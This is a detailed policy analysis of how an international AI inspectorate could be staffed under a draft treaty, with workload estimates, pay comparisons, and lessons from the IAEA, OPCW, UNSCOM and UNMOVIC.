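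The formula also leaves out work that depends on the number of training runs rather than the number of buildings, such as the written approvals in the draft treaty. Suppose developers submitted 10,000 runs a year and each took two people three days to check. That is 60,000 working days, or full-time work for 300 machine-learning researchers at 200 working days a year each.

### Random selection and trusted states

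An inspectorate can visit fewer sites if operators do not know which ones it will choose. In the invented treaty, it could visit 50 of the 200 sites each quarter, chosen at random. The work would fall from 16,000 field days to 4,000, and the staff from 320 to 80. Any one site would have a 25% chance of a visit in a given quarter, about 68% over a year and 90% over two years. If an operator were cheating at five sites, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of them in the first quarter would be roughly 76%.

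Random visits work well against lasting violations, such as the removal of chips. They work much less well against a single forbidden two-month training run, because there is about a three in four chance that no inspector would visit the site during that time. If the logs were reliable, a later inspection could still find the run.

The IAEA also varies its effort by country. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to obtain enough material for a bomb by each route, and they give more attention to routes that take less time or involve more sensitive material. By mid-2025 the agency had applied a revised version of this method to 45 states. It reports that the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and it considers better random selection and technology essential to further efficiency. An AI inspectorate could likewise visit a country with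 50,000 modern chips and experienced developers more often than one with a few hundred chips in a university.

The best evidence on how far trust can reduce inspection work comes from integrated safeguards, a lighter inspection schedule that the IAEA introduced in 2001. To qualify, a state must accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The agency must then conclude that all the state's nuclear material, including any undeclared material, is in peaceful use. Once a state qualifies, the agency can check spent fuel at some reactors once a year instead of every quarter.

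In the agency's data from 1980 to 2022, each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer inspector-days a year, after controlling for changes in the number of facilities, the amount of material and other factors. (An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility, for up to eight hours.) This cannot be the typical reduction, because across the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022 it would total more than 12,000 days, almost as much as the agency's entire annual field effort. The average state receives only about 74 field days.

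The likely reason is that additional protocols and integrated safeguards spread over the same years. Each additional protocol is associated with an increase of similar size, so the two effects cannot be cleanly separated in the data. When the outcome is the number of inspections instead of inspector-days, the saving from integrated safeguards is statistically significant only if the calculation leaves out the growth in nuclear facilities and material. A more direct and much more believable estimate from 2004 put the saving at about 5% of all inspector-days, and about 20% at reactors and plants making low-enriched fuel. In the invented treaty, those percentages would save between 16 and 64 of the 320 inspectors.

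The savings also come late, because a state usually undergoes several years of closer scrutiny before it qualifies. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had reached the necessary conclusion for 75 states. A new AI organisation would start with none, so it would need its largest inspection force at the beginning, when it had the least experience of hiring and training people.

### Staff who stay at headquarters

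The IAEA's safeguards department has about 2.2 other employees for each of its 275 regular inspectors. These include analysts, laboratory scientists, equipment technicians, programmers and managers, so there are fewer than 2.2 analysts per inspector. But the inspectors do much of the analysis themselves, and outside laboratories handled about 80% of the environmental samples in 2021.

An AI inspectorate would need a laboratory for chips rather than radioactive dust, and its analysts would have to trace hardware that is easier to move than a reactor. At the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to other staff, 320 inspectors would belong to a department of about 1,000. The total would be 640 with one other employee per inspector and 1,280 with three.

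The invented cases below assume that each inspector spends 50 days in the field, and the final column uses the IAEA's ratio. The cases leave out permanent posts and the approval of individual training runs.

| Invented case | Field days a year | Inspectors at 100 field days each | Inspectors at 50 field days each | Whole department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sites, at the IAEA's average of 11 field days per site | 2,200 | 22 | 44 | 140 |
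| 200 sites, a quarter of them chosen at random each quarter | 4,000 | 40 | 80 | 250 |
| 200 sites, quarterly visits | 16,000 | 160 | 320 | 1,010 |
| 3,000 smaller sites, quarterly visits by two people for one day | 24,000 | 240 | 480 | 1,520 |
| 200 sites, monthly visits | 48,000 | 480 | 960 | 3,040 |

An inspectorate with only enough staff for an ordinary year would have nobody free for a crisis. When the IAEA began verifying the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it created a separate office with more than 250 staff. Most came from elsewhere in its safeguards department, which did not permanently replace them. A comparable agreement with one large AI power could take a similar share of a new inspectorate's staff.

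### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspection

In 2023 Baker asked whether inspecting AI chips would burden states more than the nuclear inspections they already accept. He assumed that a treaty would regulate only very large training runs in data centres, and that inspectors would check whether the chips were present and their built-in monitoring features were intact. He compared the two systems in three ways and described the results as rough approximations.

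The simplest comparison is with the number of inspections the IAEA makes, which was about 2,900 in both 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centres at 100 to 1,000, only some of which held advanced AI chips. Even if there were 1,000 to inspect, inspectors could visit each one almost three times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total.

Baker also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine:

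n = F × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of chips to examine each year, F the number of rounds of checks a year, and p the desired chance of catching a violation. M is the number of chips a violator would need, and N the number in the world. Baker deliberately set N very high, at 2.5 billion, and assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. With one round a year and a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips. Baker estimates that the IAEA checks about 165,000 items a year (25,000 seals and 140,000 items of nuclear material). The number of chips examined each year would therefore be between about a third and three and a half times the number of items the IAEA checks.

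The last comparison is disruption. Baker assumed that inspections stop production at an average nuclear facility for two days a year, which amounts to a loss of about 0.002% of world economic output. For AI, Baker assumed that checking one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips generated all of the world's output. The loss came to 0.006%, three times as much. Baker concluded that on all three measures the burden would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as large.

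The comparison of visits is the most outdated. A market analyst cited by Baker said that the number of large data centres had doubled in the previous five years. At that rate, 1,000 sites in 2023 would become about 1,600 by the end of 2026, and 2,900 visits a year would be fewer than two per site. If the number had doubled every year, there would be 8,000 sites, each visited about once every three years. Computing capacity can also grow through larger buildings, which adds less work for inspectors because one site with 100,000 chips takes fewer flights to inspect than ten sites with 10,000 each.

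The estimate of how many chips to examine has more room for growth because Baker's figure of 2.5 billion chips was so high. If the world now had 50 million AI chips, catching a violation that needs 10,000 of them would take about 11,500 checks a year, a fiftieth of Baker's highest figure. But if total computing capacity doubled every year while the treaty's limit stayed the same, the required checks would double every year too, and the fifty-fold margin would disappear in less than six years. This would happen even if the added capacity came from faster chips rather than more of them, because a violator would then need fewer chips.

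Baker responds to the problem of growth by arguing that a world with billions of AI chips would also be much richer, so inspection would take no larger a share of its income. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but the organisation would still have to recruit the additional inspectors.

A stricter rule could increase the work far more than several years of growth. Under the draft treaty, 32 H100s could reach the upper limit on training in a year. With 50 million chips in the world, inspectors would need to make about 3.6 million checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching someone who had diverted 32. If an inspector could check 100 chips a day, that would take 36,000 field days and 720 inspectors. For a violation on the scale Baker had in mind, two or three inspectors could check enough chips, but they could not travel to all the sites.

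## Why are qualified inspectors scarce, and can a public body compete for them?

An inspectorate could hire technicians, auditors and image analysts much as other public bodies do, because many people already work in those jobs. It would struggle to find machine-learning researchers and hardware security engineers.

### Who employs the specialists

Most people qualified to inspect AI systems work outside government, and many work for the companies that an inspectorate would inspect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) used interviews with practitioners to find out where the people the US government would need in an AI emergency work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. Others work at universities, at publicly funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, and at small non-profits. The government's teams were small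 and overstretched. Hardware security engineers are probably spread more widely, since chip designers, cloud providers and defence laboratories all need them, but few will have worked on AI chips.

A strict treaty could need a large share of this pool. In the earlier example, checking 10,000 training runs a year took 300 machine-learning researchers. That is 6% of the 5,000 technical researchers at the top AI companies, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. It is also more than the roughly 200 people that the three best-known public bodies seem to have between them. The UK AI Security Institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU AI Office has just over 40 people in its safety unit, most of them technical, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.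 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has less than a third of the British institute's total staff, which suggests about 80 people at most, including administrators.

### Why knowledge goes out of date

AI expertise goes out of date faster than nuclear expertise, since an inspector who learned to measure uranium ten years ago can still do it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies update their models almost weekly, and that a new training method can make recent rules out of date. Several laws had defined frontier models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then began to train models to reason through problems step by step, using extensive trial and error after the main training run. Some of the resulting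 models were plainly at the frontier but fell outside the definitions.

An inspector who had left a company just before that change would have had the same problem, and might not have recognised the new method in a company's code. Published papers would help only partly. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about frontier AI. People who leave lose access to their colleagues' unpublished results, and the gap in their knowledge probably matters after a year or two.

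Inspection would make up for some of this. Someone who regularly read training code at five companies might know more about current methods than an employee of any one of them. That knowledge would also make the inspector a very attractive recruit for all five, and create conflicts of interest that the organisation would have to manage.

### What the specialists earn

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical jobs. The EU AI Office paid $52,000 to $109,000 a year, and the UK AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, paid $200,000 to $340,000. The European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google paid $241,000 to $422,000, with some jobs above $724,000.

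The public figures come from official pay scales and job advertisements. The company range is less reliable because it comes from salary reports on the websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, mostly for London, Dublin and Munich. It also leaves out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. According to Transformer, technical workers at the top companies can easily earn packages worth more than $1 million a year.

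EU officials pay very little tax, so the EU range is better than it looks. The EU has also begun to offer more since then. In September 2026 it opened a competition for 240 AI specialists and 254 cybersecurity specialists across its institutions, with pay starting at €8,911 a month, according to the Greek news site Insider. That is about €107,000 a year, or $126,000 at late-2025 exchange rates, which matches the bottom of the British range.

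An international inspectorate would probably start from the UN's professional pay scale, which the IAEA and the OPCW both use. The inspector job the IAEA advertised in 2024 was at grade P-3, which generally requires at least five years' experience. P-4 and P-5 are for more senior specialists. On the scale that took effect in January 2025, starting pay was about $70,000 at P-3, $85,000 at P-4 and a little over $100,000 at P-5. Staff also receive a supplement called post adjustment, which reflects living costs and exchange rates in the city where they work. If it adds 40%, a plausible figure for Vienna, starting pay at the three grades would be about $98,000, $119,000 and $142,000.

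Most staff pay no national income tax on these amounts. The United States taxes its citizens, but the organisations normally refund them. A London employee who pays 35% of their salary in tax would need to earn between about $150,000 and $220,000 to take home the same. UN pay is therefore roughly level with the British institute's, and somewhat better at the senior end. It overlaps with METR's range but is below the companies' range.

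| Employer | Yearly pay for technical specialists | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | Base pay, very little tax |
| UN scale in Vienna, starting pay from P-3 to P-5 | about $98,000–142,000 | Estimate with post adjustment, tax-free |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | Before tax |
| US federal scale, top of the highest ordinary grade | $195,200 | Before tax |
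| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Before tax |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 | Before tax, without shares |

UN staff can also claim allowances for a dependent spouse and children, a large share of school fees, help with rent on arrival, and travel home. For a family with two children at an international school in Vienna, these benefits may be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year. A 27-year-old researcher with no spouse or children would get almost none of them, and many people who have recently trained frontier models are young.

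The UN sets its pay by comparison with the US federal civil service and aims to pay 10–20% more after tax. But the US government is itself struggling to hire AI specialists on the federal pay scale. IFP budgets $195,200 for a typical technical employee at CAISI, or about $350,000 with overheads, and argues that senior researchers and team leaders need to earn more than the ordinary scale allows.

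### How the existing bodies have fared

After briefly banning ChatGPT in 2023, Italy's data protection authority tried to hire four AI specialists, but more than a dozen candidates turned the jobs down, according to International Employment Lawyer.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the EU AI Office was due to open in June 2024 with more than 140 staff. The office had about 125 in late 2025 and passed 140 only in 2026, roughly two years behind plan. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies when the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) counted only 36 officials enforcing the Act and reported that eight think tanks wanted 160 by 2030. The counts differ, probably because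 they cover different teams. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

The most senior technical jobs took longest to fill. According to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its launch. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission advertised the adviser's post in late 2024 and was still recruiting in May 2025. Both posts were vacant in September 2025. Hiring took several months even for ordinary jobs, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates took other work while they waited. The Office could also hire only EU citizens, and many of the best European researchers had moved to the United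 States or London.

The Office did have some success in hiring. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. But at least two of its staff left for similar employers in 2025.

In Britain, recruitment went much faster. Less than three months after its foundation, the AI Security Institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier companies, according to CFG. Its experienced hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff. (A May 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gave a figure of roughly 100, which may cover only the technical staff.) In October 2026 the institute listed only eight openings,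 at least four of which were general invitations to express interest.

The institute may now find it harder to keep staff than to recruit them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees had gone on sick leave with stress after an intense schedule of testing unreleased models. According to Kommersant's summary of the report, many researchers in the field were leaving their jobs because of psychological strain and doubts about safety. Higher pay would do little to relieve the strain or the doubts.

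The American centre also attracted excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). Its later troubles were largely political. In February 2025 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepared to dismiss all its probationary staff, which Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said would gut the centre. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because Burns had worked at Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, left three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent director and had lost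 other staff.

An international inspectorate could face the same objection if it hires from AI companies. If members treat a past job at Anthropic or DeepSeek as a reason to reject someone, they will exclude many of the people who know most about current training methods.

### Why some researchers accept less money

Nobody seems to have surveyed the researchers who joined these institutes, so any account of their motives is a guess based on individual cases and differences between the institutes. Pay does not explain why Irving and Leung left DeepMind and OpenAI, or why Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American educated at Harvard, chose the British institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Davies leads the institute's team that attacks models to find their weaknesses.

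The work is probably the main attraction. Davies's team tries to break through the safeguards of the newest models, shows the companies what it found, and sees them fix it. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Few academics get to study a model like that. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

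A treaty could give inspectors firmer access than the British institute has, because companies could not withdraw it at will. But the work might be duller, and inspectors could publish little of what they saw. A researcher who enjoys discovering how a model fails may not want to spend three days confirming that a company's code is ordinary. An inspectorate could offset this by giving researchers part of their time to develop new verification methods. If they spent a third of their time on this, however, the inspectorate in the example would need 450 researchers instead of 300 to do the same amount of inspection work.

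Influence over government can also attract researchers to a public body. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while working at the institute, and in September 2026 also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A government can waste this advantage. Transformer reported that staff at the American centre tested frontier models but had little influence on decisions about them, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments. An international inspector's report would go to a governing board that might ignore it for diplomatic reasons, and that prospect would deter some good researchers from applying.

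The British institute also had unusual freedom in hiring. It was set up outside much of the normal civil service bureaucracy, could pay specialists more than usual, and opened many technical jobs to nearly all nationalities. The founders of an international body could write similar freedom into its rules, but member states usually want a say in appointments and a fair share of the jobs. The body could at least recruit from a far larger pool than the EU, including Americans, Chinese, Indians and Britons as well as EU citizens.

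Location is easier to choose at the start than to change later. London has DeepMind and many other AI employers, so a researcher who moves there for a public job can find another one without moving again, and a partner in the same field can find work. Brussels and Vienna have far fewer such jobs. The Hague is under an hour by train from Amsterdam, which Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface lists among Europe's AI hubs. The cheapest solution might be to keep the headquarters in a diplomatic city and put the technical office in London or San Francisco, although it would be hard to persuade China to accept a laboratory next door to OpenAI.

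This evidence suggests that an international body could attract a few prominent researchers and probably a few dozen good ones, but it does not show that the body could attract hundreds. The British institute had almost every advantage and still took nearly two years to build a technical staff of 90. At that pace, hiring 300 would take about six years, even if nobody left.

### Too few people, too little pay, or slow hiring?

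People who discuss the "AI talent shortage" often confuse three problems that need different solutions. Too few people may have the skills. Enough people may have them but be unwilling to work for the salary. Or suitable candidates may apply but give up because the employer takes too long.

The number of applicants is a poor guide to the number of qualified people, because thousands of people want to work on AI safety but far fewer have trained or tested a frontier model. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced a new group of AI safety fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants. Yet NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a 2026 job notice for the American centre, cites a "severe shortage of candidates". The notice uses the phrase as legal grounds for skipping normal hiring procedures, so it is not a measurement. Pay is better evidence of a shortage,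 since companies would not offer some individuals hundreds of millions of dollars if equally good people were easy to find.

If there are very few specialists, higher public salaries mostly move them from one employer to another. The EU AI Office hired from the British institute, which later hired from the EU AI Office. A well-funded international inspectorate might take many of its first recruits from national institutes, weakening the bodies its members rely on for their own testing. Only training increases the number of specialists, and someone who starts now may need several years to learn the hardest jobs.

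Italy's experience fits the pay explanation better. More than a dozen qualified people were offered or considered for four jobs and said no. They may have had reasons other than money, but there was no lack of candidates. For an international inspectorate, the pay gap would be surprisingly cheap to close. The middle of the companies' European range is about $330,000, which leaves some $215,000 after tax at 35%. A tax-free employer could match that for 300 researchers by paying each of them about $96,000 more than the P-4 estimate, or $29 million a year, but it could not match the shares that companies offer. It would be harder still to explain to a veteran inspector on $119,000 why a new 29-year-old colleague earns almost twice as much. An international organisation need not adopt the UN's pay scale, since the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set their own.

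Slow hiring loses candidates, which is easy to mistake for a shortage of them. The US government's faster hiring procedures still routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and a top-level security clearance can take more than a year. An AI company can make an offer long before then. Raising the salary helps little if the candidate has already started elsewhere, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) likewise treats burdensome hiring as a separate problem from uncompetitive pay.

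The EU's 2026 competition offers a better starting salary than before, but it does not fix the hiring procedure. Applicants must first sit tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test in their field and a written exercise. This procedure can treat thousands of applicants fairly at once, but it is much less suited to persuading a particular researcher to leave Google, and the general reasoning tests do not show whether someone can spot a disguised training run.

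A new organisation could avoid delay more easily than the other two problems if its founders let it make offers directly and began vetting candidates before the treaty took effect. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to register their chips. If the inspectorate began recruiting on the first of those days, at the speed of the American government's faster hiring procedures, it might have hired only some of its inspectors, or none, by the time the registers arrived.

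## How would the organisation select, train and keep its staff?

The founders of an AI inspectorate would probably begin with the IAEA's rule for choosing among candidates from many countries. The agency's Statute, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. Subject to that, the Director General must give due regard to how much each member contributes and to recruiting from as many countries as practicable. The same article forbids staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency or disclosing industrial secrets, and members promise not to influence them.

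Formally, a recruiter may prefer a candidate from an unrepresented country over an equally good one, but not over someone clearly better. In practice, candidates are rarely so easy to rank. The two lesser considerations, financial contributions and geography, also conflict, because giving weight to contributions favours the countries that pay the most, while giving weight to geography favours the rest.

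### Competence and geography at the IAEA

The IAEA's latest two-yearly staffing report, *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), lists 1,335 regular professional posts in June 2025, of which 199 were vacant. Vacancies had risen from 144 two years earlier because a tight budget had delayed some recruitment. Each professional vacancy attracted an average of 142 applications, slightly more than half of them from developing countries.

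Only 108 of the 180 member states had a national in a regular professional post. People from 173 members had applied, so at least 65 countries had applicants but nobody in such a post. North America had 31 fewer people than its share based on what it pays, and the Far East had 52 fewer. France had 69 professionals at the agency, more than China (39) and Japan (21) together. Austria, which hosts the headquarters, had 62.

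The way the agency finds candidates may preserve some of this imbalance. In two years it made recruitment visits, in person or online, to 15 countries, usually at the host's invitation and expense. None of the 15 was in Africa or Latin America. But a determined recruiter can change the make-up of its staff fairly quickly. Of the 175 people the agency appointed in those two years, 148 were women, and women now hold just over half of its professional jobs.

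Geography sometimes rules applicants out before anyone compares candidates. In 2008 the US government's recruiters for the IAEA met specialists from national laboratories, universities and industry to discuss how to get more Americans hired. *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Workshop on Enhanced Recruiting for International Safeguards* (Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) reports that geographical considerations excluded Americans from some posts altogether, and that the participants wanted to know which ones so that applicants could avoid them. Like the participants, every member state has an interest in who is hired. In September 2025 the agency's members agreed on their latest staffing resolution after months of difficult negotiation, according to *Philippines Helps Steer Global Consensus for Empowerment of Women* (2025).

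An AI inspectorate could find good technicians, auditors and image analysts in most of its member states, but researchers who have trained a frontier model come mainly from a few companies in the United States, China and Britain. If the organisation applied the IAEA's rule to each group separately, it might meet its geographical targets overall while Americans, Britons and Chinese read nearly all the code. Other members would then have to trust the verdicts of the countries with the most at stake. The organisation could reduce this dependence by funding training posts for young researchers from countries without frontier developers. The IAEA has similar junior posts but relies on 16 governments to fund them.

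### An inspector's career

An IAEA vacancy notice from April 2025 shows how long it takes to recruit and train an inspector. Applicants needed a degree in a subject such as physics, engineering or international relations and at least five years' relevant experience. Applications closed in June 2025, and the successful candidates were to train full-time from March to August 2026. That is about 16 months from the advertisement to the start of ordinary work, and the first contract lasts only 36 months, including the training.

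Inspectors then work from an office in Vienna, Tokyo or Toronto and travel for about 100 days a year. At nuclear sites, they audit the operator's accounts, take samples and service cameras. Some become responsible for a particular site or state.

Candidates also have to consider their families and later careers. Pepper and colleagues found that spouses' difficulty in getting work in Vienna discouraged applicants from two-income households. Staff of the American national laboratories worried that they would struggle to regain their security clearances when they returned, and that their managers would not value what they had done. AI researchers might also worry about returning to their careers, since three years of confidential inspections would leave them with no publications from that time to show a future employer.

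Inspectors need more than technical experience. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, recommend more training in law, communication and negotiation. They mention a few inspectors who did not know a plant's safety rules or the legal limits of their powers, or who became combative with the operator.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) trains its inspectors through courses, role-play and practical exercises. According to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 11 new inspectors completed their initial training in the year to July 2025. Inspectors also practised interviewing through role-play in Geneva, and 18 took a course in diplomatic negotiation. In Slovakia, 13 practised reconnaissance, sampling and documenting evidence in an exercise with real chemical warfare agents.

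An AI inspectorate could build a small data centre for training inspectors and hide violations in it, such as copied serial numbers, a network cable that isn't on the plans, or an AI training run disguised as customer traffic. Trainees would search for them while an actor playing the site manager objected to every request. A machine-learning researcher would probably find the disguised run sooner than an accountant would, but would have more to learn about recording the evidence so that a hostile government could not dismiss it.

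Few people stay for a whole career. In the two years to June 2025, the IAEA moved 52 professionals to other jobs inside the agency to develop their careers, and 249 left.

### The seven-year limit

The IAEA's rotation policy limits most professional appointments to seven years. Rockwood and colleagues explain that the agency first offers a contract of two or three years, then extends it by a year or two at a time if the person performs well. The agency used to exempt inspectors because they were expensive to train and needed long-term knowledge of the places they inspected. It began applying the limit to them only in the decade or so before 2019.

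The reason for a firmer limit was partly legal. In the 1990s, staff whose contracts had ended appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. In several cases the tribunal found that after about seven years of regular extensions, an employee could reasonably expect another extension.

The limit also removes people who have stopped making an effort, opens up senior posts, and brings in people with recent skills. The Director General can fill the vacancies from countries with few staff, as members have asked. Extending contracts on merit would be fairer to good inspectors, but managers would have to record who was performing badly, and Rockwood and colleagues report that IAEA managers tend to avoid doing so.

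However, if service is strictly limited, inspectors may have to leave soon after becoming fully competent, which can take years. The best candidates may not want a job with a fixed end. The effect on independence is disputed. Inspectors may become too friendly with operators they inspect for 25 years. But inspectors who have to leave after seven years need a new employer, often their home government or the industry they inspected. Rockwood and colleagues think that a strict limit could make inspectors less independent of national interests.

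The IAEA does not seem to apply the seven-year limit to everyone. If it did, at least a seventh of the staff, or 14%, would have to leave in an average year, but the 249 departures amount to about 11% a year.

The OPCW began with a stricter limit on tenure and has been loosening it. It describes itself as a non-career organisation and, with limited exceptions, allows professional staff seven years in total. In the OPCW's 2025 update, the Director-General complained that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialities and to plan for successors. A decision of the OPCW (2023) lets at most ten people at a time stay beyond the limit, through one-year extensions totalling up to three years. In November 2024 members authorised the Director-General to rehire former inspectors. An OPCW (2025) decision allows up to 20 former staff at a time to return for another seven years. They may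 return only once, normally after at least three years away, and the Executive Council will review the arrangement in 2027.

The OPCW had rehired inspectors before. One advertisement, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, offered a single three-year term and required the returning inspector to coach colleagues and pass on knowledge. The Director-General wrote in 2025 that rehiring had noticeably improved the organisation's work. This is the judgement of a manager who wanted the power to rehire, but members have approved exceptions several times, which suggests they also found the original rule too rigid.

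A simple calculation gives the cost of turnover for the invented AI treaty with 320 inspectors:

posts needed = trained inspectors × length of stay ÷ (length of stay − training time)

If inspectors stayed for seven years, including six months' training, the organisation would need 345 posts to have 320 trained inspectors at work, and would recruit about 49 people a year. If they stayed for 20 years, it would need 328 posts and 16 recruits a year. If they stayed for three, it would need 384 posts and 128 recruits a year. The organisation could afford the extra salaries, but finding 128 suitable people every year would be much harder, and the average inspector would have been there for only 18 months.

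How long staff should stay depends on the job. An auditor who has followed one country's chip register for ten years will notice things that a newcomer would miss, but a machine-learning researcher's knowledge soon goes out of date. It would therefore make sense to let auditors, technicians and team leaders stay for a full career and to hire most machine-learning researchers for three to five years.

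The OPCW's idea of rehiring people after a break could work especially well for these researchers, who would return with up-to-date knowledge. But they would probably have spent the break at a company they would then have to inspect.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

A new organisation could avoid much of this recruitment by borrowing people. The UN tried that in Iraq and then largely abandoned it.

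After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no experts of its own and no regular budget. Governments lent it specialists and kept paying their salaries, while UNSCOM covered their travel and daily expenses. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), describes these arrangements. The first team reached Iraq in June 1991, about two months after the Council's resolution.

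According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, many countries sent their best people at first but tended to send less experienced ones over time. Most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, because their governments would not always release them again. New arrivals had a few days' briefing and training in Bahrain and spent much of their time in Iraq learning what their predecessors had known. In the early years, even headquarters experts stayed only a few months to a year.

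Borrowing staff also damaged UNSCOM's reputation for independence. In 1998 more than 40 of the roughly 60 people in its New York office were on loan from governments. Its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, as he recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). UNMOVIC acknowledges in its summary that it was sometimes difficult to show objectively that such staff answered only to UNSCOM. Many observers came to believe that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, controlled UNSCOM. Iraq accused the inspectors of gathering intelligence for hostile purposes and for a time refused to admit Americans.

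Some of the suspicion appears to have been justified. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The passage, reproduced by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, cites US government employees and classified documents. Iraq also had its own reasons to discredit the inspectors, since it later admitted hiding parts of its weapons programmes. The few governments that lent staff to UNSCOM also supplied aircraft, computers, laboratories and intelligence, often with their own crews to operate the equipment, so different employment contracts alone would not have made UNSCOM independent.

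When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999, the new body hired nearly all its experts as UN employees, who were responsible only to the UN under its Charter. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and gave every inspector several weeks' training. By February 2003 it had 75 professionals of 30 nationalities at its headquarters and more than 200 personnel in Iraq. It bought most of its own equipment, sent each sample to at least two laboratories, and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any in return.

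The wider mix of nationalities was useful in itself. UNMOVIC found that Iraq could no longer accuse every team of pursuing a hidden agenda, and that people from countries without weapons programmes sometimes tempered their colleagues' judgements. But few people had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and most of them came from a handful of states. A state with something to hide can therefore demand neutral staff in order to get inspectors who know less. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Council members wanted to keep experienced arms control experts out of UNMOVIC to placate Iraq, and that UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, was resisting.

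UNMOVIC's methods look better than UNSCOM's, but they were tested for much less time. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion, compared with more than seven years for UNSCOM. UNMOVIC also had more than two years to prepare, because Iraq did not readmit inspectors until November 2002. An AI inspectorate with four months to fill its first posts might have to borrow staff even if its founders knew the risks.

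### Inspectors on call

UNMOVIC also kept a roster of outside experts it had trained. When it needed them in Iraq, it hired them as UN staff on short contracts, so their governments did not pay them during the mission. By March 2006 it had trained 381 people from more than 50 countries, including the 30 who then worked at headquarters. More than 300 of the others confirmed they were still available, three years after the last inspection.

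The roster was cheap to keep. The Arms Control Association put UNMOVIC's budget in the years after the invasion at about $12 million, which paid for some 60 people in New York, a small office in Baghdad and the upkeep of the roster. UNMOVIC had no inspections in Iraq to pay for in those years. According to UN News' *Iraq*, UNMOVIC suggested in its final report that the world would benefit from preserving this expertise.

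The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban depends even more on people with other jobs. Its treaty has not taken effect, so it cannot yet carry out real inspections. Even with the treaty in force, inspectors would go out only after a suspicious event, so a large permanent corps would have little to do. CTBTO's *On-site inspection training* describes a programme that began in 1997 and has produced a roster of about 170 "surrogate inspectors", most of them nominated by their governments.

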